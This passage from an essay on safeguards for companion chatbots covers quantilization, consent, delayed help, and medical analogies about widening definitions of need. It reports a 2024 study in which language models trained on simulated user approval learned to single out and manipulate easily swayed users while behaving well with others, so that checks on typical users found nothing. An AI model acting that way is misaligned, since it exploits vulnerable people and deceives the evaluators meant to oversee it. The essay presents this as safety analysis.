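Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a method of limiting this. Instead of choosing the reply with the highest score, the system ranks the replies it would ordinarily give and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No reply can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. If p is the ordinary chance of some harmful kind of reply, then

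chance under the quantilizer ≤ p / q.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies tells a lonely user that the chatbot understands him better than his friends do, and that this reply scores very well. A system that always chose the top-scoring reply might send it every time. A system that picked at random from the top-scoring 10% of ordinary replies would send it at most once in 1,000 replies, and one that picked from the top 1% would send it at most once in 100. Choosing from a smaller fraction gives higher scores but less protection.

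Quantilization limits how extreme the replies are, but not how many people receive them. "How did you sleep?" is an ordinary reply, and a quantilizer could send it to every user every morning. The limit also depends on what counts as ordinary. If developers based that on last year's conversations, in which the chatbot had already begun to look for loneliness, the previous version's habits would become the baseline for each new version.

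### If the system shapes what people want

Many of these safeguards rely on consent, and a system that talks to someone every day can influence what that person consents to. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. The users were simulated, but a provider that tested these models on typical users would have found nothing wrong.

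Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since patients' gratitude for screening cannot show whether it was worthwhile. Likewise, someone who says he wants to keep using a companion chatbot after a year may be right to continue, or the year of use may have created that wish.

It would help a little if the user wrote down his goals before the first conversation and the provider asked him to renew his consent after a week away from the system. Neither step removes the influence of a year's conversation, so the most important evidence is evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot. In the loneliness example, researchers could count how often people in each group saw friends. The objection is a reason to require consent and to keep the untreated groups and outside panels as well. It is not a reason to prefer the present arrangement, because an ordinary chatbot trained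 on approval also shapes what people want, without asking them.

### If the checks leave people without help

Every check delays help for somebody. If a provider runs a year-long trial before loosening its threshold, the people the looser threshold would have found go without help for that year. This is probably tolerable for loneliness, but it wouldn't be for suicide, so a provider should be free to respond to clear emergencies at once and study the response afterwards.

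One argument in medicine against widening definitions is that wide definitions also leave need unmet, because they use up doctors' time. The AAFP's *Widening Disease Definitions* cites an estimate that a family physician would have to work more than 13 hours a day to do everything expected for 1,500 patients. It also quotes the Scottish doctor Margaret McCartney, who wrote that too much testing of well people and too little care for the sick worsen health inequalities.

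This applies only partly to a chatbot, which can hold a million conversations at once, but it does apply to the people the chatbot refers users to. If 1 in 100 of the 40 million people the looser setting adds rang a helpline, volunteers would have 400,000 more calls to answer, and callers in real danger would wait longer.

The objection is harder to answer when the existing threshold is too strict. In England in 2000, doctors had probably identified only a small fraction of the teenagers with ADHD. Requiring evidence only from people who wanted to widen the diagnosis would have protected a threshold that probably missed most cases. Checklists, panels and trials therefore need to cover the current definition as well as the proposed one. Similarly, a provider that reviews how its chatbot defines loneliness should also ask lonely people why the chatbot missed them.
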